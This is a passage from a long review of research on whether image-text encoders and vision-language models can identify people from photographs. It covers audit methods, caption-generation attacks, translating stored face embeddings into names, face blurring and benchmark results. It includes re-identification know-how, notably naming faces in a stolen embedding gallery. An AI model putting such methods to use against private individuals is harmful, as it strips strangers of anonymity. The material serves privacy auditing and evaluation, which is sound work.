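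A headline such as "CLIP can name a third of celebrities" is therefore incomplete without the encoder, the error allowed, the number of photographs and the decision rule. The number of photographs is a practical obstacle, because someone who takes a picture of a stranger on a train has only one. With ten per person, ViT-G-14 still named 18.7% of the people at 99.5% precision, but every other encoder fell to about 5% or less.

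A better rule could recover more names from the same scores, so these figures are not upper limits on what the weights contain. They could also overstate how well the encoders recognize faces. VGGFace2 and LAION-2B both come from the web, so some test photographs were probably in the training data, and an encoder may have recognized the photograph rather than the person.

The precision figures also overstate how well the method would identify strangers. About seven in eight of the people were in the training data, and every person's name was on the list. At 99.5% precision, 13 of 2,600 assigned names are wrong. In the worst case, all 13 went to the 1,000 people who were not in the training data, and the false positive rate would be 1.3%. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 passers-by on a street were in the training data, the encoder would name about 4 of the 10 correctly and give wrong names to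 about 13 of the others. The true rate may be much lower, but an audit made up mostly of celebrities can't rule out the worst case.

Bigger encoders were not consistently better at naming people. The smallest in the table, ViT-B-32, came second at the strictest precision. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports OpenAI's tests of four CLIP models, in which accuracy also did not rise steadily with size. With 2,000 celebrity names to choose from, ViT-L/14 did best, at 42.2%. The other three share a different design and, from smallest to largest, scored 37.3%, 36.3% and 38.4%. *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (Bhat and Jain, 2023) tested matching photographs with other photographs instead of names, and found that accuracy rose with model size up to a point and then fell.

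### Recovering names without a list

A list of a million names is easy to download, but it helps only if it includes the right name. Webster and Furon also tried to find names without a list, by training a language model to write captions that the encoder scores highly.

They started with Mistral-7B, an open language model, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each person. The copy writes a batch of captions, and the encoder scores each caption against 50 photographs of the person. An algorithm called REINFORCE then makes the high-scoring captions more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats 50 times. In symbols, training looks for the weights

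$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{C\sim P_\theta}\left[\sum_{X} M(X,C)\right]$$

where $P_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, $C$ is a caption it writes, $X$ runs over the photographs and $M$ is the encoder's score. A caption also loses points if it matches photographs of other people, which rewards captions that are specific to this person. Webster and Furon found that this made a big difference.

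The profession given in the captions usually becomes consistent before the name does. Early captions for photographs of John Kerry described other American politicians. Later captions for a given person tend to keep the same profession, such as sport or journalism, and change only the name.

They ran this on 4,000 of the people with five encoders, collecting about 50 names for each person. The right name was among them for 9.2% to 12.7% of people. To pick it out, they mixed the generated names with 10,000 distractors and applied the voting method. They could then name 5.2% to 7.5% of people at 95% precision.

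These rates are much lower than with a list, but nobody had to supply the right name. Webster and Furon point out that the method needs a language model that has learned about the person, or at least about similar people. Someone the encoder has memorized would be hard to find this way if they are absent from the language model's training text. The method is also slow, since each person requires a new round of training.

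### Asking vision-language models for candidates

A quicker way to get candidate names is to ask a vision-language model. Webster and Furon showed four such models one photograph of each of the 4,000 people and asked for about ten names per photograph. Some models at first refused to name people. The totals below count a success if any of the answers matched the right name to within one letter.

| Model | Right name among the answers | Named at 95% precision after filtering |
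|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.4% | 4.9% |

All of these models are now old. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in May and September 2024, each due to be retired a year after its release. The results show what was possible with the models of 2024 and can't be applied to their successors.

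GPT-4o's 52.5% is high for a single photograph, but most of the names it gave were wrong. It listed ten names for each of 4,000 people, and only about 2,100 of those 40,000 names were right, a precision of about 5%. A model that can't identify a face can still produce plausible names, and nothing in the list distinguishes the wrong names from the right ones.

Webster and Furon therefore passed the names to an image-text encoder for the same vote as before. The vote worked badly with only the generated names, but adding 10,000 distractor names made the results more precise. If all ten generated names are wrong and only one suits the person's age, sex and ethnicity, that one can win nearly every vote. With 10,000 other names, the votes for an unknown face are likely to scatter, while a name with a real link to the face stays ahead.

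The filtered figures depend on the encoder as well as the vision-language model. If GPT-4o gives the right name but the encoder doesn't recognize the person, the filter discards the name. GPT-4o's 22.3% is therefore the share of people the two models could name together with few mistakes, which may be well below the share GPT-4o alone has memorized.

### Encoders trained on blurred faces

Blurring faces before training should stop an encoder from linking them to names. DataComp, a competition to build better training datasets, tried this on its collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. A detector finds the faces in each picture, and the download software blurs the area around them by default. *DataComp* (2023) reports that blurring hardly affected general accuracy. In one comparison, accuracy on a standard object recognition test fell from 28.7% to 28.2%.

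Two encoders trained on DataComp could name 24.9% and 29.8% of the people at 95% precision, despite the dataset's face blurring. Webster and Furon conclude that the blurring was probably too weak.

One weakness was that the detector missed some faces. In a check of 3,293 pictures, it found every clearly visible face in 90.5% of the pictures that had any, so about one in ten of those pictures kept at least one unblurred face. If the misses were spread evenly, someone with 100 photographs in the dataset would have about ten with their face unblurred, and in the training experiments ten photographs per person were often enough for a model to name them. The misses were probably uneven, because the detector worked on pictures shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes small background faces the easiest to miss.

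The blur itself also leaves information behind. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of hiding faces and found that Gaussian blur protected privacy least. It is the most common method and the kind DataComp uses. Gaussian blur spreads each pixel's value over its neighbours without discarding it, so somebody who knows the exact software and settings can approximately reverse it. Training an encoder doesn't reverse the blur, but it can link a name to whatever still distinguishes one blurred face from another. Covering the face with a black box removes those differences. With the right settings, replacing the face with a few large blocks of average colour also resisted reversal. *Privacy Blur* found that these alternatives reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks.

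An encoder trained on blurred faces can still become sensitive to clear faces in general. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) found 213 units that responded selectively to human faces in image classifiers trained on ordinary pictures, and 142 in those trained on pictures with blurred faces.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who downloads DataComp's images can turn off the face blurring. The dataset also includes the coordinates of every detected face, which makes the faces easy to extract.

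### How much was face, and how much hair, clothing or setting?

An encoder could also have learned names from clues around the blurred face. A politician may have the same haircut and stand in front of the same flags in every picture. VGGFace2 photographs show a small area around the head, so some of these clues were available in the test too.

Webster and Furon tested this with two altered versions of the photographs, one cropped strictly to the face and one with the surroundings kept but the face heavily blurred. The figures are the share of people named at 95% precision.

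| Encoder | Training faces | Original photograph | Face only | Face heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 (LAION-2B) | clear | 44.8% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14 (DataComp) | blurred | 36.3% | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16 (DataComp) | blurred | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.51% |

These figures don't entirely agree with the main extraction results. ViT-L-14 named 36.3% of the people here but 24.9% in the main results, with the same encoder and precision. ViT-G-14 differs less, at 44.8% here and 47.4% there. The paper doesn't explain the differences, so a gap of ten points between two encoders may mean little. The ViT-B-16 result is also odd because it is identical to two decimal places with and without the crop.

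ViT-L-14's fall from 36.3% to 2.1% is too large for such discrepancies to explain. The crop also hurt ViT-G-14, perhaps because few training images show only a face, but that model still named more than half as many people as before. If ViT-L-14 had lost the same proportion, it would have named about 21% of the people. Its link between names and the face itself seems much weaker, which suggests that the blurring was partly effective.

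Hair and setting alone were not enough either, since ViT-L-14 named almost nobody when a heavy blur covered the face. The encoder seems to need both the face and these other clues, though the scoring rule may exaggerate this. If removing the hair moved half of the right name's votes to similar names, the right name would still rank first, but its lead over the runner-up could fall below the threshold, and the person would count as not named. So the test can't measure what share of the result is due to the face.

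Another test suggests that CLIP gives faces no special weight. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the identity-verification company Persona, measured how much the similarity between two photographs changed when an equal area of either the face or the background was covered. The face filled about a third of each picture. For CLIP, covering either had about the same effect, whereas for dedicated face recognition networks, covering the face had a much larger effect. The test compares images with images, so it doesn't measure how CLIP matches an image to a name, but it does show that the background can affect CLIP's embedding as much as the face does.

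### Naming people from stored face embeddings

In September 2026, Rubab and colleagues found a way to look up names from the face embeddings stored in a conventional gallery, without giving the encoder a photograph. CLIP normally can't use these embeddings, because it and the face recognition network were trained separately and arrange faces differently. But *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, had reported that a simple linear transformation can convert embeddings between the two networks.

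To find the transformation, they run the same photographs through both networks. For photograph $i$, let $a_i$ be the face recognition embedding and $c_i$ the CLIP embedding, with averages $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$. They choose the matrix $W$ that makes the translated embeddings as close as possible to the real CLIP embeddings, and then apply it to a new face $a$:

$$W^*=\arg\min_W\sum_i\left\lVert(a_i-\mu_a)W-(c_i-\mu_c)\right\rVert^2,\qquad \tilde c=(a-\mu_a)W^*+\mu_c$$

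This takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor and uses no names. An auditor can then compare the result, $\tilde c$, with the text embeddings of a list of names, in the same way as the embedding of a photograph.

The transformation was fitted on 3,500 photographs of 350 celebrities and tested on 1,500 photographs of 150 others, with a list of 500 names to choose from. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. CLIP chose the right name for 88.7% of the original photographs, and two related encoders, MetaCLIP and SigLIP, did so for 70.1% and 47.0%. With translated embeddings and CLIP's list of names, the best face recognition network chose the right name 63.0% of the time and ranked it in the top ten 92.0% of the time. Embeddings that were untranslated, or translated with random numbers, did no better than guessing.

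The design of the face recognition network made a large difference. ArcFace, a convolutional network, which is an older type, reached only 16.7%. To check that the design was responsible, Rubab and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a transformer trained on the same data with the same objective. The convolutional network scored 24.7% and the transformer 63.0%.

This experiment also gives better evidence than the cropping test about whether CLIP relies on faces or their surroundings. Face recognition networks learn to keep what distinguishes one face from another and to ignore the setting, and the transformation can't restore what the network discarded. Some information about appearance survives, since users could search the translated embeddings with phrases such as "a smiling young woman with blond hair". But a rough description would rarely single out one celebrity in 500,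 whereas the translated embeddings did so 63% of the time. CLIP, which learned from unblurred pictures, must therefore link many of these names to the faces themselves.

The method also creates a security risk. If a thief stole a gallery of embeddings with no names or photographs, and could run the same face recognition network on other photographs, they could put names to some of the records. The photographs needn't resemble the ones used to make the gallery. When Rubab and colleagues fitted the transformation on one collection and used it on another, they named 25.3% of faces correctly with one of the transformer networks, against 25.4% when they fitted it on the second collection itself. With ArcFace, fitting it on a different collection reduced accuracy from 12.4% to 4.9%.

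The encoders mostly name famous people. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection, CLIP named 16.0% of people who had one photograph there and 87.1% of those with more than 50. Lengthening the list of possible names from 500 to 4,000 lowered the second transformer network's score only gradually, from 61.0% to 49.5%.

Rejecting people who were not on the list was much harder than ranking those who were. To test rejection, Rubab and colleagues listed only half the test celebrities and set a threshold on the top score. When the threshold allowed 1% of the photographs of unlisted people to be named, the best translated embeddings correctly named 25.9% of the photographs of listed people, compared with 55.5% for CLIP's own embeddings. Allowing 10% raised these figures to 61.5% and 83.7%. The results at 1% varied a lot between runs, probably because the threshold depended on about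 seven or eight photographs.

The right name often still came first after translation, but its lead over the other names was less reliable, so no threshold separated listed from unlisted people well. Dedicated systems are far better at telling the two groups apart. The best ones in the NIST tests missed 3% to 5% of enrolled people, even under a stricter limit on false matches.

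## Tests of assistants asked who is in a photograph

In July 2025, a software developer sent the same four pictures to six vision-language models and told them to list every notable person from left to right and write nothing else.

The first picture showed Barack Obama during his 2008 presidential campaign. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL named him. GPT-4.1 refused, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the room without naming anyone. Another picture showed Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, walking with his wife, Priscilla Chan. Gemini, Qwen and Llama named both, but Llama put them in the wrong order. Mistral identified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive who doesn't look like her but often appears in photographs with Zuckerberg. Mistral probably recognized Zuckerberg and guessed who was next to him. A third picture showed somebody who isn't famous,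 and no model gave a name.

The hardest picture was a poster for the film *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, with four actors in costume. Gemini named all four in the right order. Qwen gave the characters' names instead. Llama wrote that it couldn't identify the people, then suggested three actors from an earlier Fantastic Four film and the novelist Michael Chabon. Mistral listed five actors for the four people, mixing the casts of earlier films, and got none right.

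The studio released this poster in April 2025, after Gemini's stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025. If that cutoff is accurate, Gemini cannot have been repeating the caption of a stored picture and must have used something it had learned elsewhere, though not necessarily the actors' faces. The casting had been public for about a year, so a model could have identified the film from the costumes and the cast from news articles. The order of the names is modest evidence that Gemini did use the faces. One of the four actors is a woman, so a model that had learned the cast but not the faces would have had about a one in six chance of putting the three men in the right order.

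Four pictures are enough to show that some assistants named public figures on request and others did not, but far too few to estimate a success rate. A model that recognizes only half of well-known politicians would still have a 50% chance of passing a test on one of them. The developer tried Gemini on more pictures of public figures and roughly estimated that it was right over 90% of the time, but a reliable estimate would require pictures of hundreds of people.

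### Choosing from four names

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) contains 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, each with four options. Of these, 300 are about a celebrity's identity. On the celebrity questions, random guessing scored 29.0%, and the best open models, InternVL2-76B and Qwen2-VL-72B, both scored 68.7%.

GPT-4o scored 28.0% on Narayan and colleagues' multiple-choice celebrity test, no better than guessing. Yet when Webster and Furon asked it for about ten names per photograph, the right one was among them for 52.5% of people. GPT-4o probably scored low on the multiple-choice test because it often declined to choose, and Narayan and colleagues marked any reply without a recognizable option as wrong. They found that it had often refused their questions about age, sex and race. Its celebrity score therefore probably reflects its willingness to identify people more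 than its ability to do so.

For the models that did answer, multiple choice has the opposite effect and makes them look better than they are. Suppose a model recognizes a share $k$ of the celebrities and, for the rest, guesses among the $m$ options that still look plausible. Its accuracy is then

$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{m}$$

If the model guessed among all four options whenever it didn't recognize a celebrity, an accuracy of 68.7% means it recognized about 58% of them. If it could usually rule out two options because they were the wrong sex or age, it recognized about 37%.

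Scores therefore depend heavily on which wrong options are offered. Narayan and colleagues showed this with questions about age. One model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 88% when the wrong answers were random and 53% when they were close to the right one. They did not report the same comparison for celebrities.

Multiple choice is also a closed-set task, so the model never has to produce a name itself or indicate that it can't identify the person.

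### Writing the name without options

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,500 questions that ask a model to name what is in a picture without giving it options to choose from. About 500 of them concern public figures. The researchers, who work at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, excluded pictures with captions, labels or watermarks. They also discarded near-duplicates of pictures in LAION and in Common Crawl, another large public collection of web data, and replaced some of them with screenshots from videos. This made a model less likely to have seen the exact picture in training.

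Their main measure is plain accuracy, but for each subject they report an F-score, which combines two measures. With $A$ for the share of all questions answered correctly and $P$ for the share of attempted answers that are correct, the published figures match

$$F=\frac{2AP}{A+P}$$

A model that declines when it is unsure can raise $P$, but it lowers $A$ if it declines questions it would have got right.

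On the people questions, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.9 out of 100, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 26.2 and GLM-4.6V scored 10.7. Zhou and colleagues left out the people scores of all the closed models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, because those models refused too often. That matches how GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved in July 2025, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had named every public figure it was shown. The omitted models included the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A different prompt or model version could explain the discrepancy.

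These scores don't measure the share of public figures that a model knows. Zhou and colleagues tried every question on five leading models, discarded those that all five answered correctly, and removed some of the other easy ones. This removes many of the most famous people, unless some of the five models refused to name anyone, in which case even very famous faces could have stayed in.

The test may also favour its makers' own model, Kimi. The first questions came from Moonshot's internal word lists, and the team used Kimi and GPT to find further subjects. Outsiders can't easily check for this bias, because the public release omits the questions about people due to copyright concerns, according to the *WorldVQA* dataset card.

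Free answers are also harder to mark than multiple choice. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026), a paper on age estimation, researchers prompted a model to name the person if it knew them and otherwise to write "Unknown". For one set of photographs, they accepted any name fewer than five letter changes away from the correct one. This allows for a missing accent, but it would also accept "Gong Li" for "Jet Li". For another set they had no correct names, so they asked the same model in a new conversation whether the person was the one it had named, and checked ten cases by hand. A model that confuses two people could easily repeat its mistake when asked again.

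### Names from models aligned on anonymized data

Developers can take names out of the data they use to connect an image encoder to a language model. Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *The Phantom Menace*, tested whether this stops the finished model from naming people. They collected 50 pictures of each of 500 celebrities and removed those in which software could read the person's name. They tried 30 prompts on five open models. The encoders and language models inside these systems had been trained on largely unfiltered web data. The later training data for the two LLaVA models and PaliGemma contained no names of individuals, while about 2,000 of the 114 million captions used for the two versions of BLIP-2 named one of the celebrities.

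All five models still named people. The table shows how often the right name appeared in the reply to "Who is the celebrity in the picture?"

| Model | Original picture | Face pixelated | Face pixelated and background replaced by a landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| PaliGemma | 7.7% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| BLIP-2 (Flan-T5) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 6.8% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
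| BLIP-2 (OPT) | 4.6% | 6.4% | 3.7% |

The models trained on anonymized data named people about as often as BLIP-2 did. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that the link between face and name comes from the earlier training of the encoder and the language model, and that later training on anonymized data does not erase it. As evidence, they report that the models named a celebrity more often the more often the name appeared in LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection.

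These tests don't show how a language model can interpret an encoder's embedding of a particular person when no training example connected the two. One possibility is that an encoder like CLIP already places a person's face close to their name in its embedding space. Training on pictures of things like dogs and beaches teaches the projector to convert image embeddings into input for the language model, and the same conversion might then work for faces.

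The wording of the prompt had a large effect on naming rates. LLaVA-1.5 gave the right name for 4.1% of pictures when asked about "the person", 9.6% when asked about "the celebrity", and 0.1% when asked only to describe the picture. A low naming rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized the people pictured.

LLaVA-1.5's results also show how much multiple choice helps. The model chose the right celebrity for 46.7% of the *FaceXBench* questions, almost five times its best rate in Caldarella and colleagues' test. The two tests used different celebrities, and Caldarella and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model, but guessing and hints from the options probably explain much of the gap.

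The results with pixelated faces are harder to interpret. Caldarella and colleagues reduced each detected face to a grid of 10 by 10 blocks, and most of the naming rates fell only slightly. They conclude that blurring gives people little protection. But the small drop may also mean that much of the naming never depended on the face, since hair, clothes and posture were still visible, even with a new background. The increase for one BLIP-2 model probably means little, because the first column averages six wordings of the question and the others use only one.

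### Naming someone whose face has gone

A model can also recognize a famous photograph as a whole and remember who is supposed to be in it. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from 2026, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. They replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one in each of 132 well-known images, left the rest of the scene unchanged, and asked 36 models who was in the picture.

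Six of the models named the original person for at least half of the images. The highest rate was 72.7%, and Kimi K3's was 62.1%. The person's original face was no longer in the picture, so the models must have got the name from the rest of it.

When Bao and colleagues showed Kimi K3 only the face region, it distinguished the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. For those 55 images, it still judged the full photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. The familiar scene seems to have influenced its judgment more than the unfamiliar face did.

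The Obama photograph is also a weak test of face recognition, because a model may recognize the widely published campaign picture without recognizing his face. Ordinary snapshots of Obama, cropped to the face, would be a better test. This problem matters less for private individuals, because few of them appear in a photograph that a model would have memorized.

The reverse experiment suggests that a model may not mention a face it can recognize. Bao and colleagues inserted famous people into scenes where they could not have been, such as a writer who died in 1912 into the 1942 film *Casablanca*. They used only people Kimi K3 could name from a portrait alone. When asked whether the picture was authentic, Kimi K3 identified the inserted person or the contradiction in only 5.8% of cases. The figure was also 5.8% for GPT-5.6, and 27.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The inserted faces may have been smaller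 or less clear than the portraits, but the question probably mattered too, because it did not ask for a name.

### A model that recognized almost nobody

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, wanted to compare how models handle known and unknown faces, but found that the InternVL3.5 family recognised too few celebrities to be included. They tested its 14-billion-parameter version on 21 very famous men, using four pictures of each that an image generator had made from a single photograph by changing the pose, lighting, clothes and hair.

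The model correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump all four times each, and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo once. In its 84 replies, it gave the right name 9 times, said it didn't know 10 times, and gave a wrong name 65 times.

The generated pictures may not have been perfect likenesses, but other models still recognized people in them. Shahgir and colleagues counted a person as recognized if a model named them in at least one of the four pictures. By that standard, Qwen3-VL with only 2 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion each recognized 10 of 14 East Asian celebrities, while InternVL3.5-14B recognized none. The larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, recognized 8.

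Size clearly isn't enough, then. Training data is the most likely reason for the difference, although the families also differ in their image encoders and training methods. The results in *WorldVQA* also support this explanation. GLM-4.6V scored less than half as much as Qwen3-VL-235B on people, but it was not far behind on the other eight subjects, with an overall score of 19.0 against 23.5. Developers could produce this pattern through their choice of captions, for instance by removing names or including more celebrity news. Size may still help when the data is similar, since Qwen3-VL scored 13.1 on people with 32 billion parameters and 26.2 with 235 billion.

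Shahgir and colleagues also looked for where a name appears inside a model. They used the logit lens, a method that converts a model's intermediate activations into words as if they were its final output. In Gemma 3 12B, they followed one patch of a picture of Jungkook, a singer in the South Korean group BTS, through the model's layers. Up to about layer 30, the words were unrelated to him. His name appeared around layer 34, and "BTS" appeared in the deepest layers. In this example, the model went from the face to the name and then to a fact about the person, as a database lookup would.

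### Wrong names

InternVL3.5-14B gave 74 names, of which 9 were right, a precision of 12%. It twice identified Lionel Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo, another footballer. It gave the seven members of BTS mostly Korean names, answering "Park Yohan" in 10 of its 28 replies about them. Wrong names like these suit the face, so a user who doesn't know the person has little reason to doubt them.

The prompt may have encouraged guessing, because its only permitted reply was a sentence of the form "The person in the image is", followed by a name. The model still sometimes wrote that it couldn't identify the person, as it did for three of the four pictures of the businessman Jack Ma. In the fourth, it called him Chen Songlian and gave no sign that it was guessing.

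Several pictures of the same person make guesses easier to spot. The model gave the same name all four times only for Obama and Trump, so a user who accepted only unanimous answers would have received two names, both correct. The votes in the audits of image-text encoders work similarly, and neither method helps someone who has only one photograph of a stranger.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* reports that most of the models gave 90% to 100% confidence for most answers, although none got even half of the questions right. Even the best-calibrated model, Kimi K2.5, had an average gap of 37.9 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. These figures cover all kinds of subjects, so the gap for faces alone could be larger or smaller.

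*FaceXBench* and the anonymized-data experiment measured only how often models were right, so their results can't show how many wrong names a user would have to accept along with the right ones.

### Differences between groups of public figures

In pilot experiments, Shahgir and colleagues found that the models they evaluated recognized East Asian male celebrities more consistently than other groups, such as African male celebrities. They reported no rates and used the observation only to decide whose faces to include in their main test.

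InternVL3.5-14B, by contrast, got 9 of its 16 replies about Obama, Trump, Ronaldo and Messi right, but none of its 68 replies about the 17 East Asian men. The researchers had added those four because they were exceptionally famous, so the gap may reflect fame as much as ethnicity. All 21 people were men, so the results can't be compared by sex.

A developer's choice of training data could make a model better at recognizing people of some nationalities than others. In *WorldVQA*, up to half of the subjects in each category could be specific to China, and all the models with published people scores came from Chinese developers. Zhou and colleagues do not break the people scores down by nationality, so it is unclear whether these models do better on Chinese public figures than on others.

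A model may name fewer people from one group because it is worse at telling their faces apart, or because its training data contained fewer captioned pictures of them. To separate these causes, a tester would have to compare people whose names appear in a similar number of captions, in whatever languages the model learned from. Caption counts strongly predicted naming in the experiment by Caldarella and colleagues, so a tester who ignores them could easily mistake a difference in press coverage for a difference in face recognition ability.

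## Tests on other face tasks: matching strangers and estimating age

A model may fail to name someone because it never learned to link that face to a name, or because it is bad at telling faces apart. Verification tests measure only how well it tells faces apart, because matching two photographs requires no name. If a vision-language model does much better with people it can name than with strangers, it is probably recognizing them as well as comparing their faces.

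### Same person or different people?

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open models on six standard verification tests. Each test had 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no". Nine of the models had an average accuracy within half a percentage point of 50%, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer every time. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, compared with 97.3% for a dedicated network.

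The gap between Qwen2-VL-7B and the dedicated network was much wider when the photographs were harder to match. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 93.3% and the dedicated network scored 99.8%. On AgeDB-30, which tests recognition across a 30-year age difference, the scores were 66.0% and 98.3%.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also tested a dedicated face recognition network trained on synthetic faces. It can't have memorized many real people, yet it averaged 92.8% accuracy, almost 12 points more than the best vision-language model. The study left out commercial models because the photo collections' licences didn't allow testing them.

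A tester can't make a model stricter if it only answers yes or no, so later studies asked for a score from 0 to 100 and set a threshold on it. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the model wrongly accepts photos of different people as a match at the same rate as it wrongly rejects photos of the same person. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

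Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, measured this for open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2-VL-7B was again the best general-purpose model, with an equal error rate of 8.5% on the IJB-C collection but 34.4% on RFW. The researchers attributed the difference to the number of pictures per person, which averaged about 20 photographs or video frames in IJB-C and fewer than four in RFW. The final score was an average over every pairing of one person's pictures with the other's, so the model's errors partly cancel out when there are enough pictures.

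These tests also measured whether models tell some groups' faces apart better than others. On RFW, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that Qwen2-VL-7B was right for 76.7% of pairs of white people and 60.4% of pairs of African people, while the dedicated network scored 99.3% and 98.3%. But on IJB-C, Öztürk and colleagues found the highest error rates among white people for five of the eight models that gave usable scores. RFW's pictures come from a celebrity collection, so a model could also do better on one group because it recognizes more of the people in it.

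### Research volunteers and infrared cameras

In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) used pictures from research collections, which show people a model is unlikely to be able to name. They paired ordinary photographs with infrared or thermal ones, which makes the faces harder to match.

The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had an equal error rate of only 2.9% on near-infrared pictures, which look much like black-and-white photographs. This is good evidence that a vision-language model can match people it has never learned about. Hairstyles and other features that stay the same between pictures may have helped, but they would have helped with celebrities too.

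Qwen3-VL-8B did much worse when the researchers allowed fewer false matches. On CASIA, a collection of pictures of 725 people, it accepted only 35.1% of same-person pairs when the threshold let through 1% of different-person pairs. Two dedicated networks, one of them trained only on ordinary photographs, accepted at least 99.8%. With thermal pictures, which look very different from photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B's equal error rate rose to 12.9% in one collection and 28.8% in another.

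On near-infrared pictures, the model's equal error rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8% when it was shown an example of a matching pair and a non-matching pair.

### A general model that seems to beat the specialists

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, August 2026) reports a result that appears to reverse the order, putting a multimodal model ahead of dedicated face recognition networks. On 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, Google's Gemma 4 31B had an equal error rate of 1.3%, compared with 5.6% for MagFace, the best of three dedicated networks by this measure.

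At a strict threshold, the dedicated networks did better again. When only one different-person pair in 10,000 could pass, they missed about 6% of same-person pairs, while Gemma 4 missed 21.4%. Part of the reason may be that the vision-language models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, and a threshold can't separate pairs that have the same score.

The dedicated networks' results are also odd. MagFace missed 6.2% of same-person pairs when the threshold allowed one false match per 10,000 different-person pairs, and still missed 5.6% when it allowed one in 18. Allowing over 500 times as many false matches recovered only about a tenth of the missed pairs, which suggests that MagFace was comparing two different people in the rest. Some pictures contain several people, and the software that cropped each picture to one face for the dedicated networks may have picked the wrong person. The vision-language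 models received the whole picture. A dedicated network did far better on this collection in the test by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, though they used different pairs.

Estrada-Real and colleagues add that the models may have trained on public collections like this one, in which case Gemma 4 could have recognized some of the people, or even the photographs. The result shows that open models have improved a lot since 2025, but it is weak evidence that they now match strangers better than dedicated networks do.

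None of these studies tested thresholds strict enough for searching a large gallery. Such a search would also be slow with a vision-language model. Öztürk and colleagues report that about 10,000 comparisons of people in IJB-C, each involving many pairs of pictures, took around 20 days on a single high-end processor. A dedicated system only has to compare precomputed embeddings.

### Celebrities against people who don't exist

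Most verification tests can't separate comparing faces from recalling who people are, because they don't record which people a model knows. Shahgir and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two.

The test used generated pictures of 14 East Asian celebrities and of East Asian men who don't exist. The pictures of each nonexistent man were made from one synthetic portrait. The same image generator made both sets, so its visual quirks shouldn't favour either group. All the faces belonged to men of similar ethnicity, so a model couldn't rule out options by sex or ethnicity.

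The set of known faces differed by model. Qwen3-VL-8B recognized ten of the men, including five members of BTS.

In each question, a label marks a face in one picture, and the model has to find the same person among four faces in a second picture. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. The models answered in two ways, directly with a letter and after writing out their reasoning.

They also tested whether the information needed for the answer was present inside the model, using what they call a representation probe. It takes the model's internal vectors for patches of the marked face and compares them with those for each of the four options. If $R$ is the set of vectors for the marked face and $O$ the set for one option, the usual form of the score is

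$$\mathrm{MaxSim}(R,O)=\sum_{r\in R}\max_{o\in O}\frac{r\cdot o}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert o\rVert}$$

The probe pairs each patch of the marked face with its closest match in each option, then selects the option with the highest total similarity. The researchers computed this at every layer of the language model and reported the result from the best layer.

| Model | Known faces, direct answer | Invented faces, direct answer | Known faces, probe | Invented faces, probe |
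|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 97.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2% | 56.9% | 93.2% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9% | 65.7% | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.8% | 32.4% | 61.2% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

Every model matched known faces better than invented ones. But Qwen3-VL-8B can also compare faces it has never seen, since it scored 65.7% on invented faces, far above chance. Allowing for lucky guesses, it solved about 54% of the questions about invented faces and 79% of those about known faces.

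Shahgir and colleagues argue that a model needs a word for what it sees. In their account, a model can match faces by name if it can name them, but otherwise fails to use details present in its representations. They point out that the probe beats the model's answers by a wider margin for invented faces than for known ones.
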